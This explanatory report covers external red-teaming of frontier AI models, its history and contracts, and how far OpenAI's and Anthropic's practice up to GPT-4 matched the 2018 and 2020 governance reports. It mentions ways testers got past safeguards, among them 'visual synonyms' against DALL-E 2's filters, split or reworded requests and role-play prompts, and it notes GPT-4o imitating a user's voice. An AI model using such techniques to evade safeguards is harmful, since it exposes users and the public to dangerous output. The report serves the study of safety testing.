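# External red-teaming of frontier AI models, compared with what the 2018 and 2020 governance reports asked for

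## What red-teaming is and how outsiders test an unreleased model

Red-teaming is a structured effort to find flaws in a plan, an organization or a system by using an attacker's mindset and methods. External red-teamers are not employees of the developer, although it often picks and pays them. They test frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of the work is pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before customers or the public can use it. OpenAI has brought in outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, 2024).

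Two governance reports from 2018 and 2020, written by people from universities, nonprofits and AI companies, had already urged developers to attack their own systems in search of flaws. The 2020 report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, also called for a task force to research third-party auditing. People use "red-teaming" for several different activities, which we need to distinguish before comparing what companies then did with what the reports asked for.

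### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team represented the Soviet Union.

The military meaning later widened. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted devil's advocates and independent advisory boards as red teams, alongside people who play the enemy. One of the successes it described was a Navy program, begun in the early 1970s, that looked for ways the Soviet Union might threaten American missile submarines. The board credited the program's long life partly to its access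 to details of its target, its freedom to criticize, and its direct contact with a senior official outside the submarine program who could order changes. The board also listed the usual reasons red teams fail: the bureaucracy "captures" them, they are too far from decisions to influence them, or they leak their findings and lose the trust of the people in charge. Much of the later argument about AI testing repeats items from this list.

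Computer security adopted red-teaming in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency set teams to simulate attacks on classified systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary describes a *red team* as a group authorized to imitate an adversary's attack on an organization. Its *blue team* entry covers the defenders and adds a neutral white team as referee. An AI exercise may have no blue team. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a workshop summary, lists whether blue-teaming is planned among the questions to ask about any exercise. The developer's own staff usually take the blue role, making repairs after the attack instead of defending during it.

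Language models differ from the ordinary software for which red-teaming methods were first developed. A typical software flaw comes from an isolated mistake, such as a badly configured access control, which a programmer can fix by reading the code and changing a few lines. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out that AI models succeed and fail in ways people do not predict, that nobody can tell from a model's internals why it gave a bad answer, and that many known weaknesses have no fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool an image classifier, for over a decade with little progress. The difference is one of degree, because computer security also has flaws that are hard to fix, such as Spectre, a class of processor weaknesses that Sinha and colleagues mention. Still, it limits what a developer can do with a finding,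 since blocking the one prompt that worked leaves similar prompts open, and the developer has to add further safeguards around a model that stays vulnerable.

The harms differ too. Conventional red teams worry mostly about damage to the organization that hired them, whereas those testing a chatbot have to consider that it may hurt its user or help that user hurt somebody else. Judging that risk can take a chemist, a virologist or a psychologist, which is one reason to use testers from outside the company.

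AI red-teaming has lost some of the discipline of older red-teaming. Sinha and colleagues find it short of formal rules of engagement, realistic imitation of adversaries and procedures for disclosing flaws. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises by AI companies and others and found that goals, testers, access and reporting all varied. Some testers under time limits kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce. Only half of the cases led to public examples of what went wrong. Feffer and colleagues accept that red-teaming can be useful, but think that offering it as the answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater".

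### Red-teaming, evaluation and audit

Red-teaming is deliberately trying to make a model behave badly in order to find its flaws. For example, a company that worries its unreleased model could help someone make a chemical weapon might hire a chemist to try to get dangerous advice out of it. The chemist rephrases refused questions or breaks a forbidden request into innocent-looking parts, then gives the company the conversations in which this worked, with a judgment of how serious each one is. One success proves that a flaw exists, but a week without success is only weak evidence that there are none, since another chemist might try something else. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make the general point that the worst behavior testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do.

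A laboratory could instead give the model a fixed set of chemistry tasks and mark the answers by a rule written in advance. This is an evaluation, a repeatable test of what a model can do or tends to do, with a defined scoring method. The laboratory can run the same tasks on next year's model and compare the results. Each method can inform the other, and Ahmad and colleagues describe using red-teamers' prompts as starting points for automated evaluations.

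Evaluation scores depend heavily on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. A poor chemistry score may mean that the model knows little chemistry, or that the testers did not know how to draw out what it knows. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, notes that the best technique can differ considerably from one model to the next, so a developer's own employees are unusually well placed to find it. Outside testers therefore either need the developer's help or risk underestimating the model.

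In a third-party audit, an independent outsider assesses whether a developer's claims or conduct meet a stated standard. Unlike a red-teamer, an auditor starts with a claim the company has published, such as that its model gives a novice no meaningful help with chemical weapons, and decides whether the evidence supports it. The auditor might check which version of the model the chemist tested, whether the laboratory's tasks resemble what a weapon-maker would need to know, and whether the filters the company describes are running in the product. The audit may draw on company records and staff interviews as well as tests. The claim must be definite enough to check. The 2020 report called this a verifiable claim, meaning a falsifiable statement whose likelihood of being true people can judge by evidence and argument.

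Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from the security literature that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about their weaknesses. Staff who expect to be graded have a motive to hide things from the person grading them.

Companies do not apply these distinctions consistently. In 2024, Ahmad and colleagues used "red-teaming" to include scientists' assessments of how well OpenAI's o1 models could write biology protocols. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) classed expert assessments of a model's capabilities as "subject-matter expert probing" and kept "red teaming" for stress tests of safeguards. Whether the chemist's work counted as red-teaming would therefore depend on the year and on whether the model's safeguards were switched on. An announcement that outsiders red-teamed a model, without further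 detail, doesn't show whether they tested its capabilities or its safeguards.

### An engagement from selection to release

External red-teaming has no standard procedure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on the protocols for external assessment, its scope, or how to disclose the results. Still, most engagements follow roughly the same order.

The developer begins by choosing the testers. At OpenAI, according to Ahmad and colleagues, internal teams set the first testing priorities because they have seen the early results and know what abilities to expect. The outside testers may then add to or refine those priorities. Some testers are individual specialists. Others are organizations, including four that come up often. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo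 Research specializes in deception, including whether a model hides its aims or abilities from the people testing it. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. At the start of 2026 it reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is its smaller US government counterpart, called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Organizations can also turn work down. In deciding, they weigh how risky a system looks and how much they would learn from it, according to Brundage and colleagues.

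The developer and the tester then sign a contract with a confidentiality agreement. The developer has most of the leverage because it has the model. Such contracts are usually private, but OpenAI has published excerpts from its own. They require testers to submit any publication for written approval. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors compensation, either money or free use of its models, though some decline it. The company states that no compensation depends on the result.

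The developer then decides which version of the model to let outsiders test. This is normally a checkpoint, a version saved during training, which may differ from the one customers eventually get. An early checkpoint without safeguards shows what the model is capable of, but Ahmad and colleagues warn that it may be clumsy to use and that the findings may be out of date by launch. A late checkpoint with safeguards is closer to the product, though it may still lack the account monitoring used on the released version. Testers sometimes get a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to answer any request, however harmful. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) finds that most third-party evaluations have reached checkpoints through an API, an interface that lets a tester's software send requests to a model on the developer's computers.

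Outside testers have the most freedom during the testing itself. The developer supplies instructions and an interface, and may set the topics or leave them open. Within those bounds the testers choose their methods, particularly when an organization brings its own evaluation, but they do not control the testing conditions. Brundage and colleagues list low limits on the number of requests, software bugs that appear only after hours of running, and model updates partway through testing that invalidate earlier results.

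The testers write up their findings and send them to the developer. OpenAI usually asks red-teamers for the prompt and the model's response, the type of harm, a risk rating and the reasons for it. Company staff then decide whether each example breaks an existing policy. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave.

The developer also decides what to do about the problems testers find. It can retrain the model, filter its inputs and outputs, watch for misuse or accept the risk. For example, after testers caught GPT-4o imitating a user's voice, OpenAI built safeguards and an evaluation to detect departures from the preset voice. Outsiders often cannot tell how well such fixes work. According to the Carnegie Mellon summary, companies in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied often gave no specifics about their mitigations or did not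 evaluate them.

The public learns about this testing mainly from the system card, a document the developer writes and publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The developer chooses how much of the outside testers' work to include. Some cards name the testers, while others mention third parties only in general terms. Testers may publish a fuller account if their contract allows it.

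Finally, the company also decides whether to release the model. Outside findings can influence that decision, but the contract terms OpenAI has published cover confidentiality and publication and give testers no vote on the launch.

### Access, time and independence

Access, meaning what testers can see and do, is one of three features of these engagements that later caused most of the arguments. With black-box access, testers can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access lets them inspect the model's internal workings, including its weights, the numbers set during training. Gray-box access falls between the two and might include the model's written reasoning. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that white-box access allows stronger attacks and fuller interpretation of the model. It also adds a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, to information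 such as training data, code and the developer's internal test results.

If the model refuses a question, a chemist with only black-box access cannot tell whether it could answer without its safeguards, and another prompt may still draw the answer out. Testing a helpful-only version would largely settle this. OpenAI reported in late 2025 that it had given some testers models with fewer safeguards and had shown several organizations its models' reasoning. Two months later, Brundage and colleagues still described such access as limited in duration and scope, and wrote that evaluators rarely if ever saw training data or model internals.

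External tests vary in how long they last and how close to release they take place. Brundage and colleagues say testers usually get no more than a few weeks, and often only days, and that pre-release access rarely starts more than a few weeks before launch. However, OpenAI's submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes more than 100 red-teamers who saw successive versions of GPT-4o over several months. Having longer to test is better, but starting earlier is not always better. Testers who start early may examine a model that changes before launch, but if they start late, they may find a serious flaw when fixing it would mean postponing the release.

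Testers' independence depends on who selects them, who pays them and who can silence them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, outside evaluations typically happen when a company opts in, or when it commissions and pays for them. Testers who refuse payment still depend on the developer for access, and may not get its next model if they embarrass it. Publicly funded government institutes are also dependent as long as they rely on companies to volunteer their models. Testing without an invitation is risky too, because researchers who probe models may lose their access or face legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes.

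Contracts differ in how much control they give a developer over what testers publish. A redaction right lets the developer remove some information from a report before publication, while a right of approval, as in OpenAI's excerpts, lets it block the whole report. Both powers most restrict the testers with the deepest access, because more of what they know is confidential. Separating testers completely from the developer would not solve the problem. The Defense Science Board saw a trade-off between independence and interaction, and warned that a red team with too little contact with the program it challenges becomes "just another sideline critic".

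## What the 2018 and 2020 reports asked for

Both reports came out more than two years before ChatGPT and deal with drones, phishing, self-driving cars and medical software at least as much as chatbots, so applying their requests to frontier models takes some interpretation. The requests are also more modest than today's arguments about AI testing might suggest. Much of what sounds like a demand is a suggestion or a question for others to research.

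### Two workshops

The 2018 report began with a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017, titled "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired it. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and practical, to focus the report. A year later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) described how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to cause deliberate harm within about five years, and what might stop them. Most of its 26 authors came from universities and think tanks. Three, Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI.

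The Cambridge centre's page for the report lists it as peer-reviewed, but the report's appendix describes only a draft sent to workshop participants and other experts. The report also acknowledges that its authors still disagreed about much of it.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* grew out of a second workshop, held in San Francisco in April 2019 for people from universities, AI companies and civil society. By then more than 80 organizations had published ethical principles for AI, but outsiders had no good way to check whether the organizations followed them. The report notes that people trust airliners because of the laws, technologies and institutions behind aviation safety, not because of manufacturers' publicity. It proposes ten mechanisms that could do a similar job for AI, including red-teaming, third-party auditing, secure hardware and rewards for people who report biased or unsafe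 behavior.

The 2020 report lists 59 authors, of whom ten gave OpenAI as an affiliation and five worked at Google. According to a note on the first page, authorship "does not imply endorsement of all aspects of the report", except for the five corresponding authors. Experts drafted the subsections in their fields, the corresponding authors revised them, and nobody formally peer-reviewed the whole report. When the report came out, OpenAI said it would "be looking to adopt several of these mechanisms in the future", but did not specify which.

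Neither report was binding. Both were proposals by groups of individuals, some of whom worked for the companies that would have to carry them out.

### Red-teaming as a borrowed practice

Two of the four main recommendations in the 2018 report relate to outside testing. Recommendation 3 is that the AI field should find good practices in areas with more experience of dual-use technology, meaning technology that can serve peaceful or harmful ends, and import them where they fit. Computer security is the main model. The workshop's participants thought extensive red-teaming was "clearly valuable" to import. But a footnote describes a red team as security experts, members of the host organization, or both, so a company could follow the recommendation without using outside testers.

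Recommendation 4 is to involve a wider range of people in discussions of malicious use, including civil society groups, national security experts, ethicists, businesses and the general public. It does not include letting any of them attack a developer's model.

The 2018 report's firmest sentence on red-teaming comes a page later, under Priority Research Area 1, on learning from cybersecurity. It says that using red teams extensively to find and fix security vulnerabilities and safety issues "should be a priority of AI developers, especially in ...". But the sentence appears in a list of topics for further research, which developers should then implement "as appropriate", and the executive summary mentions only a need to "explore and potentially implement" red-teaming. The report explains that its aim was to draw attention to promising measures rather than make specific proposals that might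 not work. A company accused of ignoring the report could therefore fairly describe its recommendations on red-teaming as a research agenda.

Appendix B sets out part of that agenda. At the time, researchers had written many theoretical papers on how to fool machine-learning systems, but systematic stress-testing of real ones had "only just begun". Brundage, Avin and colleagues thought red-teaming was especially suited to AI-assisted hacking and adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs that make a model fail. Their examples were mostly public competitions and shared tools, including the Cyber Grand Challenge, run by the US defense research agency DARPA, and a 2017 competition in which researchers attacked and defended image classifiers.

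They then asked who should be responsible for running red-team exercises, what would give them a reason to do it, and how to make sure that organizations act on the lessons. They also asked how one company could warn others that are open to the same attack without teaching the attack to criminals, what skills it takes to break an AI system, and whether those are the same skills it takes to build one. In a nearby passage on cash rewards for finding flaws, they asked whether governments or charities could pay where a company will not, which suggests one possible incentive for red-teaming.

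The hardest question on the list is whether red teams can find most serious vulnerabilities, or whether "the surface area for attack" is too broad. A chatbot accepts any text a person can type, so its attack surface is extremely broad. If it is too broad, even extensive red-teaming is useful only for the flaws it finds, and a developer can't use it to claim that a model has passed.

### In-house red teams and outside auditors

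The 2020 report, which shares ten authors with the 2018 report, turned the idea of red-teaming into a formal recommendation that organizations developing AI run red-team exercises to explore the risks of their own systems, and share best practices and tools for doing so. OpenAI later quoted the report's definition of red-teaming in its documentation for GPT-4, and Ahmad and colleagues cite the report in OpenAI's account of its external testing.

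The report supports this recommendation by arguing that developers struggle with "unknown unknowns", the risks they have not thought to look for, and that people who did not build a system may find it easier to think like its attacker. Those people could still work for the same company, in another department. The report notes that a growing number of companies have their own red teams and calls in-house expertise valuable for organizations that can afford it, because AI systems differ so much from one another.

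On balance, the 2020 report treats red-teaming as something a company mainly does to itself. Its section on bounties contrasts red-teaming, which brings "internal resources to bear", with bounty programs, which give outsiders a way to raise concerns. A passage in the section on computing power for universities points the other way. There the report sees "considerable value in independent third parties stress-testing the models developed by others", and refers back to its pages on red-teaming. It adds that researchers who can run a copy of a model themselves might find problems that they would miss when testing it remotely. But the passage supports a request for governments to spend more on academic computing, and asks nothing of developers. The mismatch may be there because different experts drafted different subsections.

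The report did not ask for independent red teams. If it had, a company that picked, paid and silenced its testers would have failed to do what the report asked. Complaints about independence therefore have to rest on what the report said about auditing.

The idea of using outside red-teamers gained ground after the 2020 report. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, December 2021), a summary and update in *Science* by twelve of the original authors, said that an independent third party could carry out red-teaming. The reason concerned competition law far more than honesty. The law limits what rival companies may tell each other, and a third party between them lowers the risk that a joint exercise looks like collusion. By 2024 the everyday meaning had moved further, and *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) describes AI red-teaming as organizations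 commissioning external experts to attack their systems. The 2020 recommendation did not ask for outsiders, although it will seem to if read with this later meaning in mind.

#### The community of red-teamers

After its formal recommendation, the 2020 report makes a more ambitious suggestion, that it would be "beneficial to experiment" with a community of professional red-teamers from different organizations and backgrounds who focus on one well-defined kind of AI. They could publish best practices, study cases together, hold workshops and argue for helpful policies. Someone who had seen several companies' systems would notice attacks that worked on all of them. Small companies that could not afford a good red team could share the cost of one. The idea had a slight precedent in 2019, when developers of language models compared notes on the risks of their different systems.

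The report identifies two practical obstacles: deciding how much such a group should cover, and protecting companies' secrets. Companies in the fields that would gain most from pooling knowledge, such as self-driving cars, often guard it most closely. As a fallback or supplement, the report suggests shared resources for non-proprietary information.

A footnote warns that red-teamers who work together closely may all come to use the same approaches, and that this "excessive homogeneity" could create a false sense of security when those approaches fall short. The formal recommendation has a similar problem, because companies that share tools will tend to look for the flaws those tools are good at finding. The warning is best read as a reason to want variety among testers, and it is a better argument for bringing in new kinds of experts than anything in Recommendation 4 of the 2018 report.

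#### Auditing

Developers have good reasons to keep some things private, including trade secrets, personal data and systems that others could misuse, but this secrecy also lets them escape scrutiny. The case for auditing is that a company can give an outside auditor "privileged and secured access" to the private information behind its claims, while the public learns only the auditor's conclusions.

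The 2020 report describes four forms auditing could take: an independent body with government-backed powers to punish, an arrangement among government agencies, one or more private expert organizations, or an internal audit followed by publication of at least some of the results. An auditor could examine, among other things, how and how thoroughly a developer tested its system. The report calls auditing a possible "meta-mechanism" because it can assess the quality of other safeguards, including red-teaming. To assess red-teaming, an auditor would need to examine only how the company ran the attacks and what it did about the results, without repeating the attacks.

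*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) also said that government, civil society and others should hold auditors accountable. It pointed to financial accounting, where companies prefer auditors with a reputation to protect. It considered licensing auditors but doubted that one license could cover such a varied field. It left open whether the audited companies, large firms in the industry or taxpayers should pay for audits. It also raised the possibility of a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and private organizations compete to design and run the oversight.

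The 2020 report formally recommends only that interested groups set up a joint task force to research options for conducting and funding such audits. It does not ask any developer to submit to one. This caution made some sense at the time because, as the report acknowledges, there were no established techniques for auditing AI systems. Avin and colleagues asked for more the following year. They called it essential that auditors have strong incentives to report accurately and protection when they raise concerns, and they argued that audits build trust only if failing one has real consequences.

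### The seven requests

The two reports contain seven requests that can be used to judge what companies did. Neither report lists them in this form, and they do not all carry the same weight.

| | Request | Standing in the reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers red-team their systems extensively | Formal recommendation in 2020; the word "extensive" comes from 2018 |
| 2 | Developers share red-teaming practices and tools | Formal recommendation in 2020 |
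| 3 | A community of red-teamers forms across companies | Discussion only, 2020 |
| 4 | A wider range of experts takes part | Formal in 2018 for debates about misuse; discussion only for testing |
| 5 | Independent auditors get privileged, secured access | Discussion only, 2020; the formal recommendation is for a task force to research auditing |
| 6 | Funding and accountability keep auditors truthful | Funding is a research topic for the task force; accountability is discussion only |
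| 7 | Results become public where possible | Discussion only for audits, 2020; a formal request to share AI incidents partly overlaps |

Only the requests to red-team and to share methods are formal recommendations to developers about red-teaming itself. The reports clearly present the other five ideas favorably, but a company that ignored them would not have refused a recommendation.

The request for publication is the hardest to trace. On audits, the 2020 report says only that auditors' results "might be made publicly available", as happens in other industries. It separately recommends that developers share more information about AI incidents, and it defines an incident broadly enough to include unexpected behavior that *could* cause harm. If a red-teamer gets an unreleased model to give working instructions for a weapon, that arguably counts. On this reading, developers should report at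 least some of what their red teams find, though they could do so anonymously and through a trusted intermediary. The reading is tentative because the report is mostly about systems already in use.

The request for a wider range of experts is also partly an extrapolation. The 2018 recommendation is about discussion, and the 2020 text wants people from "different organizations and backgrounds" in a community that did not yet exist. Applying both to the choice of testers is reasonable, because testers with the same training tend to miss the same things. The 2020 report makes a similar point about its own workshop, which it says had too few women, people of color, people with disabilities and people from low-income communities, and needed more geographic and political variety.

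### What neither report required

Neither the 2018 report nor the 2020 report set a minimum time for testing. Neither asked developers to test a model before every release, to let outsiders test it before launch, or to give anyone outside the company a veto. Later critics asked for some of these things, and may have been right to, but a company that gave its testers only five days did not break a rule in either report.

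A few passages in the 2020 report come close to asking for external testing before release. One of its ten recommendations is that developers pilot bounties for outsiders who find bias and safety problems in their systems, but it does not say to do this before release. An appendix borrows a definition of responsible AI development that includes safety testing during development, assessing a system's social impact before release, and "being willing to delay the release" until it is clear that the system poses no risk to the public. This definition leaves the decision to the company, and none of the recommendations repeats it. Another appendix gives examples of claims developers might make, including a promise to work with qualified third parties to weigh the risks and benefits of publishing a system.

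That example shows a weakness in basing oversight on verifiable claims, because a company that never promises to consult outsiders can't be caught breaking that promise. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* partly addressed this. It said that auditors could also measure developers against independent standards, though it did not write those standards, and it concluded that regulation would be needed to make companies provide evidence for important claims.

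The 2018 report comes closest to describing an outside veto. Appendix B raises the possibility of institutions that would hold back dangerous AI research papers until someone had developed safeguards, while preserving the researchers' credit for the discovery. Brundage, who co-wrote the report, remains unconvinced by a stronger version of this idea for products. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that government approval before deployment "will rarely if ever be the right approach for AI".

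The reports also say little about a developer's duties to testers who have found a flaw. The 2018 report mentions fixing flaws as well as finding them, but neither report gives red-teamers a right to hear what happened next. Such duties are better established in computer security. Sinha and colleagues find that AI red teams often have no explicit accountability mechanisms. They make the host organization responsible for giving researchers acting in good faith reasonable legal protection and for keeping the red team informed about the status of disclosure.

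### Paid testers bound to secrecy

Suppose a company pays a chemist to spend three weeks attacking an unreleased model. The chemist signs a contract that forbids disclosing anything about the work, and gives the company a dozen conversations in which the model gave dangerous advice. The company makes some fixes and launches the model with a system card that mentions testing by outside experts. How many of the seven requests has the company met?

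A company that picks a chemist to test its model for chemical weapons risks has certainly red-teamed it, at least in that area. Neither report sets conditions on who employs the red team or whether its members keep their findings confidential. The chemist also brings expertise that software companies tend to lack, but one expert chosen by the company goes only a little way toward meeting the request for a wider range of experts. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), responding to the 2020 community proposal, warns that developers who select their own red-teamers may capture the evaluation process and end up with too narrow a set of experts and values.

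The company can still share its methods, because the contract binds only the chemist. The contract does more harm to the proposed community. The community's main benefit was that people who had worked on several companies' systems would recognize attacks common to all of them, but this chemist cannot tell a second company about an attack that worked on the first. A better contract would keep the dangerous answers secret but let the chemist discuss general techniques. This would be consistent with the 2020 report, which asks companies to share only what is not proprietary.

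The company has done nothing to meet the requests on auditing. The chemist saw a private model but none of the records needed to judge a claim about it, and nobody asked for such a judgment. Secrecy is a bigger problem here than the chemist's payment. The 2020 report lists audited companies among those who might pay for audits, and the accountants it cites as an example are also paid by their clients. But an auditor cannot earn a reputation for accuracy with reports that only the client reads. A confidential audit could still be accountable if a regulator saw it, and two of the report's four forms of auditing involve government in some such way, but the chemist's findings went only to the company.

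The company can therefore correctly say that it followed the 2020 red-teaming recommendation, even though its critics are also right that nobody independent has checked its model. Whether the chemist was an employee or a contractor makes little difference to either claim.

### Where the authors went

Several people who signed these reports later became responsible for red-teaming, either as developers or as testers. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, with Amodei as chief executive, making them responsible for a company that has to decide how much outsiders may see. Logan Graham, a researcher at Oxford in 2020, went on to lead Anthropic's internal red team for frontier risks.

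Others went on to work at organisations that test models. Elizabeth (Beth) Barnes was at OpenAI when the 2020 report appeared and later founded METR. Charlotte Stix, then at Eindhoven University of Technology, is now chief governance officer at Apollo Research. Jade Leung was governance lead at OpenAI before becoming chief technology officer of UK AISI, according to *Jade Leung*, a profile by GovAI, the research group she helped to found. She also advises the British prime minister on AI.

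Heidy Khlaaf came from safety engineering. In 2020 she worked at Adelard, a private company that the report cites as an example of those that might compete in a regulatory market. She later became chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization that often criticizes the industry.

Brundage led the work on both reports. He joined OpenAI between them and ran its policy research, then its team on readiness for artificial general intelligence. He left in October 2024 (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*) and founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI. He traces the idea for AVERI to the 2020 auditing proposal.

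These careers make it hard to argue that the companies had never heard of the requests. Some testers also share a past with the companies they test. For example, METR's founder and one of Anthropic's founders are former colleagues who put their names to the same report on how to check developers' claims. Such ties are a reason to want the accountability that the report asked for, so that outsiders don't have to rely on the good faith of people who know each other. They aren't evidence of bias, though, and they may help a tester get access.

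Still, treating the 2020 recommendations as promises by each of these people would be unfair. Amodei signed only the 2018 report. Of the others, only Brundage was a corresponding author in 2020. According to the note on the report's first page, the rest do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

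## The first outside red teams, up to GPT-4 (2020 to 2023)

By 2022 both OpenAI and Anthropic were asking outsiders to attack their models. OpenAI picked experts and published its own account of the risks, while Anthropic hired hundreds of crowdworkers and published their attacks. OpenAI then used the expert approach on a larger scale for GPT-4.

### An image generator and a crowd

In early 2022, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), outside experts tested DALL-E 2, which turns written descriptions into pictures. Red-teamers found that "visual synonyms", descriptions of things that look like forbidden content without naming it, could get past the defenses against sexually explicit images. OpenAI strengthened those defenses before deploying DALL-E 2. It also published a document on the system's risks and limitations, which included a warning, as quoted in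 an article archived by the AI Incident Database, that even a harmless preview could lead others to invest more in the same technology.

OpenAI had therefore red-teamed its own system, as the 2020 report recommended. It also partly met the requests for a wider range of experts and for public results by choosing specialists and publishing the document, but there was no independent audit.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's approach. The company paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States, most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to talk to an AI assistant and get it to say harmful things. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, workers rated their success from 0 to 4. They did not know which model they were attacking. The models came in three sizes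 and four types, including one trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people's choices between replies are used to train a second model to score replies, and the first model is then trained to earn high scores.

The RLHF models became harder to attack as they got bigger, while the other types showed no such trend. A system that wrote 16 replies and showed only the two that scored as least harmful was the hardest to attack at any size, though it tended to stay harmless by being evasive. These results depend on people's judgments of what counts as a successful attack, and agreement was only poor to fair when reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the conversations.

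The crowdworkers' testing also had weaknesses. Anthropic did not know whether a worker who got bomb-making instructions from a model knew enough chemistry to judge them. None of the attacks asked for harmful computer code, even though the models had been trained partly on code. Anthropic's own staff found that a model often gave harmful responses when asked to play a malevolent character, but the workers' data contained no attacks of this type. Most workers earned a fixed sum per set of conversations, so some reused a template, asking for insults that began with a different letter each time.

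Ganguli and colleagues released all 38,961 attacks, after filtering out possible personal information, along with the workers' instructions, their pay and the statistical methods. Among the reasons against releasing the data, they listed bad press for Anthropic and the possibility that somebody would train a harmful model on it. They noted that most organizations have strong incentives to keep such findings to themselves. They also regretted deciding on the release "in a vacuum" and wanted a neutral forum for such questions, similar to the community of red-teamers suggested in the 2020 report. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the paper, had also signed the 2018 report.

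Anthropic met the requests to red-team extensively, share its methods and publish its results. It did much less to widen the range of experts, since it recruited people for their willingness rather than their knowledge. Of the 115 workers who answered a survey, about two-thirds had a degree, twice the national share.

Openness was also easier for it than for a team of specialists, because hate speech and insults were among the most common things the crowd tried to elicit. A file of successful attacks by weapons chemists would be far more dangerous to publish, so it would be unfair to expect OpenAI to release everything its GPT-4 testers found.

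### Recruiting the GPT-4 testers

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside testers the same month. The *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023, reports that there were more than 50. Their fields included chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, fairness, economics, law, education and healthcare. Some worked on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. OpenAI chose the fields partly because earlier models had caused trouble in them and partly because users were increasingly interested in them.

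In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI quoted the 2020 report's definition of red-teaming. Gretchen Krueger, who co-wrote the 2020 report, also co-led the system card, and Miles Brundage and Jade Leung contributed to it, according to the credits in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Lama Ahmad, who later co-wrote OpenAI's paper on external red-teaming, led the expert program.

The testers saw several versions of the model. One, which OpenAI called GPT-4-early, could follow instructions but had minimal safeguards. Others were precursors of the launch version, with safeguards still in development. The base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions or given safeguards, was too hard for the experts to use effectively. OpenAI first asked the experts to test the areas it guessed were riskiest, then adjusted its priorities as results came in. It ran another round of testing when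 it added new safeguards.

*OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), a Financial Times article, drew on interviews with more than a dozen of the testers. Each tester spent 10 to 40 hours on the work over several months, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. If those hours were typical, 50 people put in 500 to 2,000 hours in total, at most about one person's working year. The testing period was longer than for many later models, but the testers worked part-time and put in fairly few hours.

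One exception was Nathan Labenz, co-founder of the video-editing startup Waymark, who was an OpenAI customer when the company invited him to preview the model. He put his other projects aside and tested it full-time for two months, several times the upper end of Murgia's range. He described this in *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, the podcast he hosts.

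OpenAI acknowledged weaknesses in how it selected testers. It had picked people for their research or experience in known areas of risk, so they tended to have advanced education or industry backgrounds, and typically had ties to English-speaking, Western countries. OpenAI thought these backgrounds had probably affected how the testers interpreted risks and how they tested the model's politics and values. It also thought its selection method favored the risks that academics and AI companies already worry about.

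The testers' accounts suggest that this mattered. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, told Murgia that at one point the model "acted like a white person talking to me". Roya Pakzad, who studies technology and human rights, tested it in English and Farsi and found that it invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi, a problem that testers working only in English would have missed. OpenAI acknowledged that it had designed and tested its safeguards mostly in English. It later recruited more widely, and its *GPT-4o System Card* reports work with outside red-teamers from 29 countries who together spoke 45 languages.

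### What the testers found and what OpenAI changed

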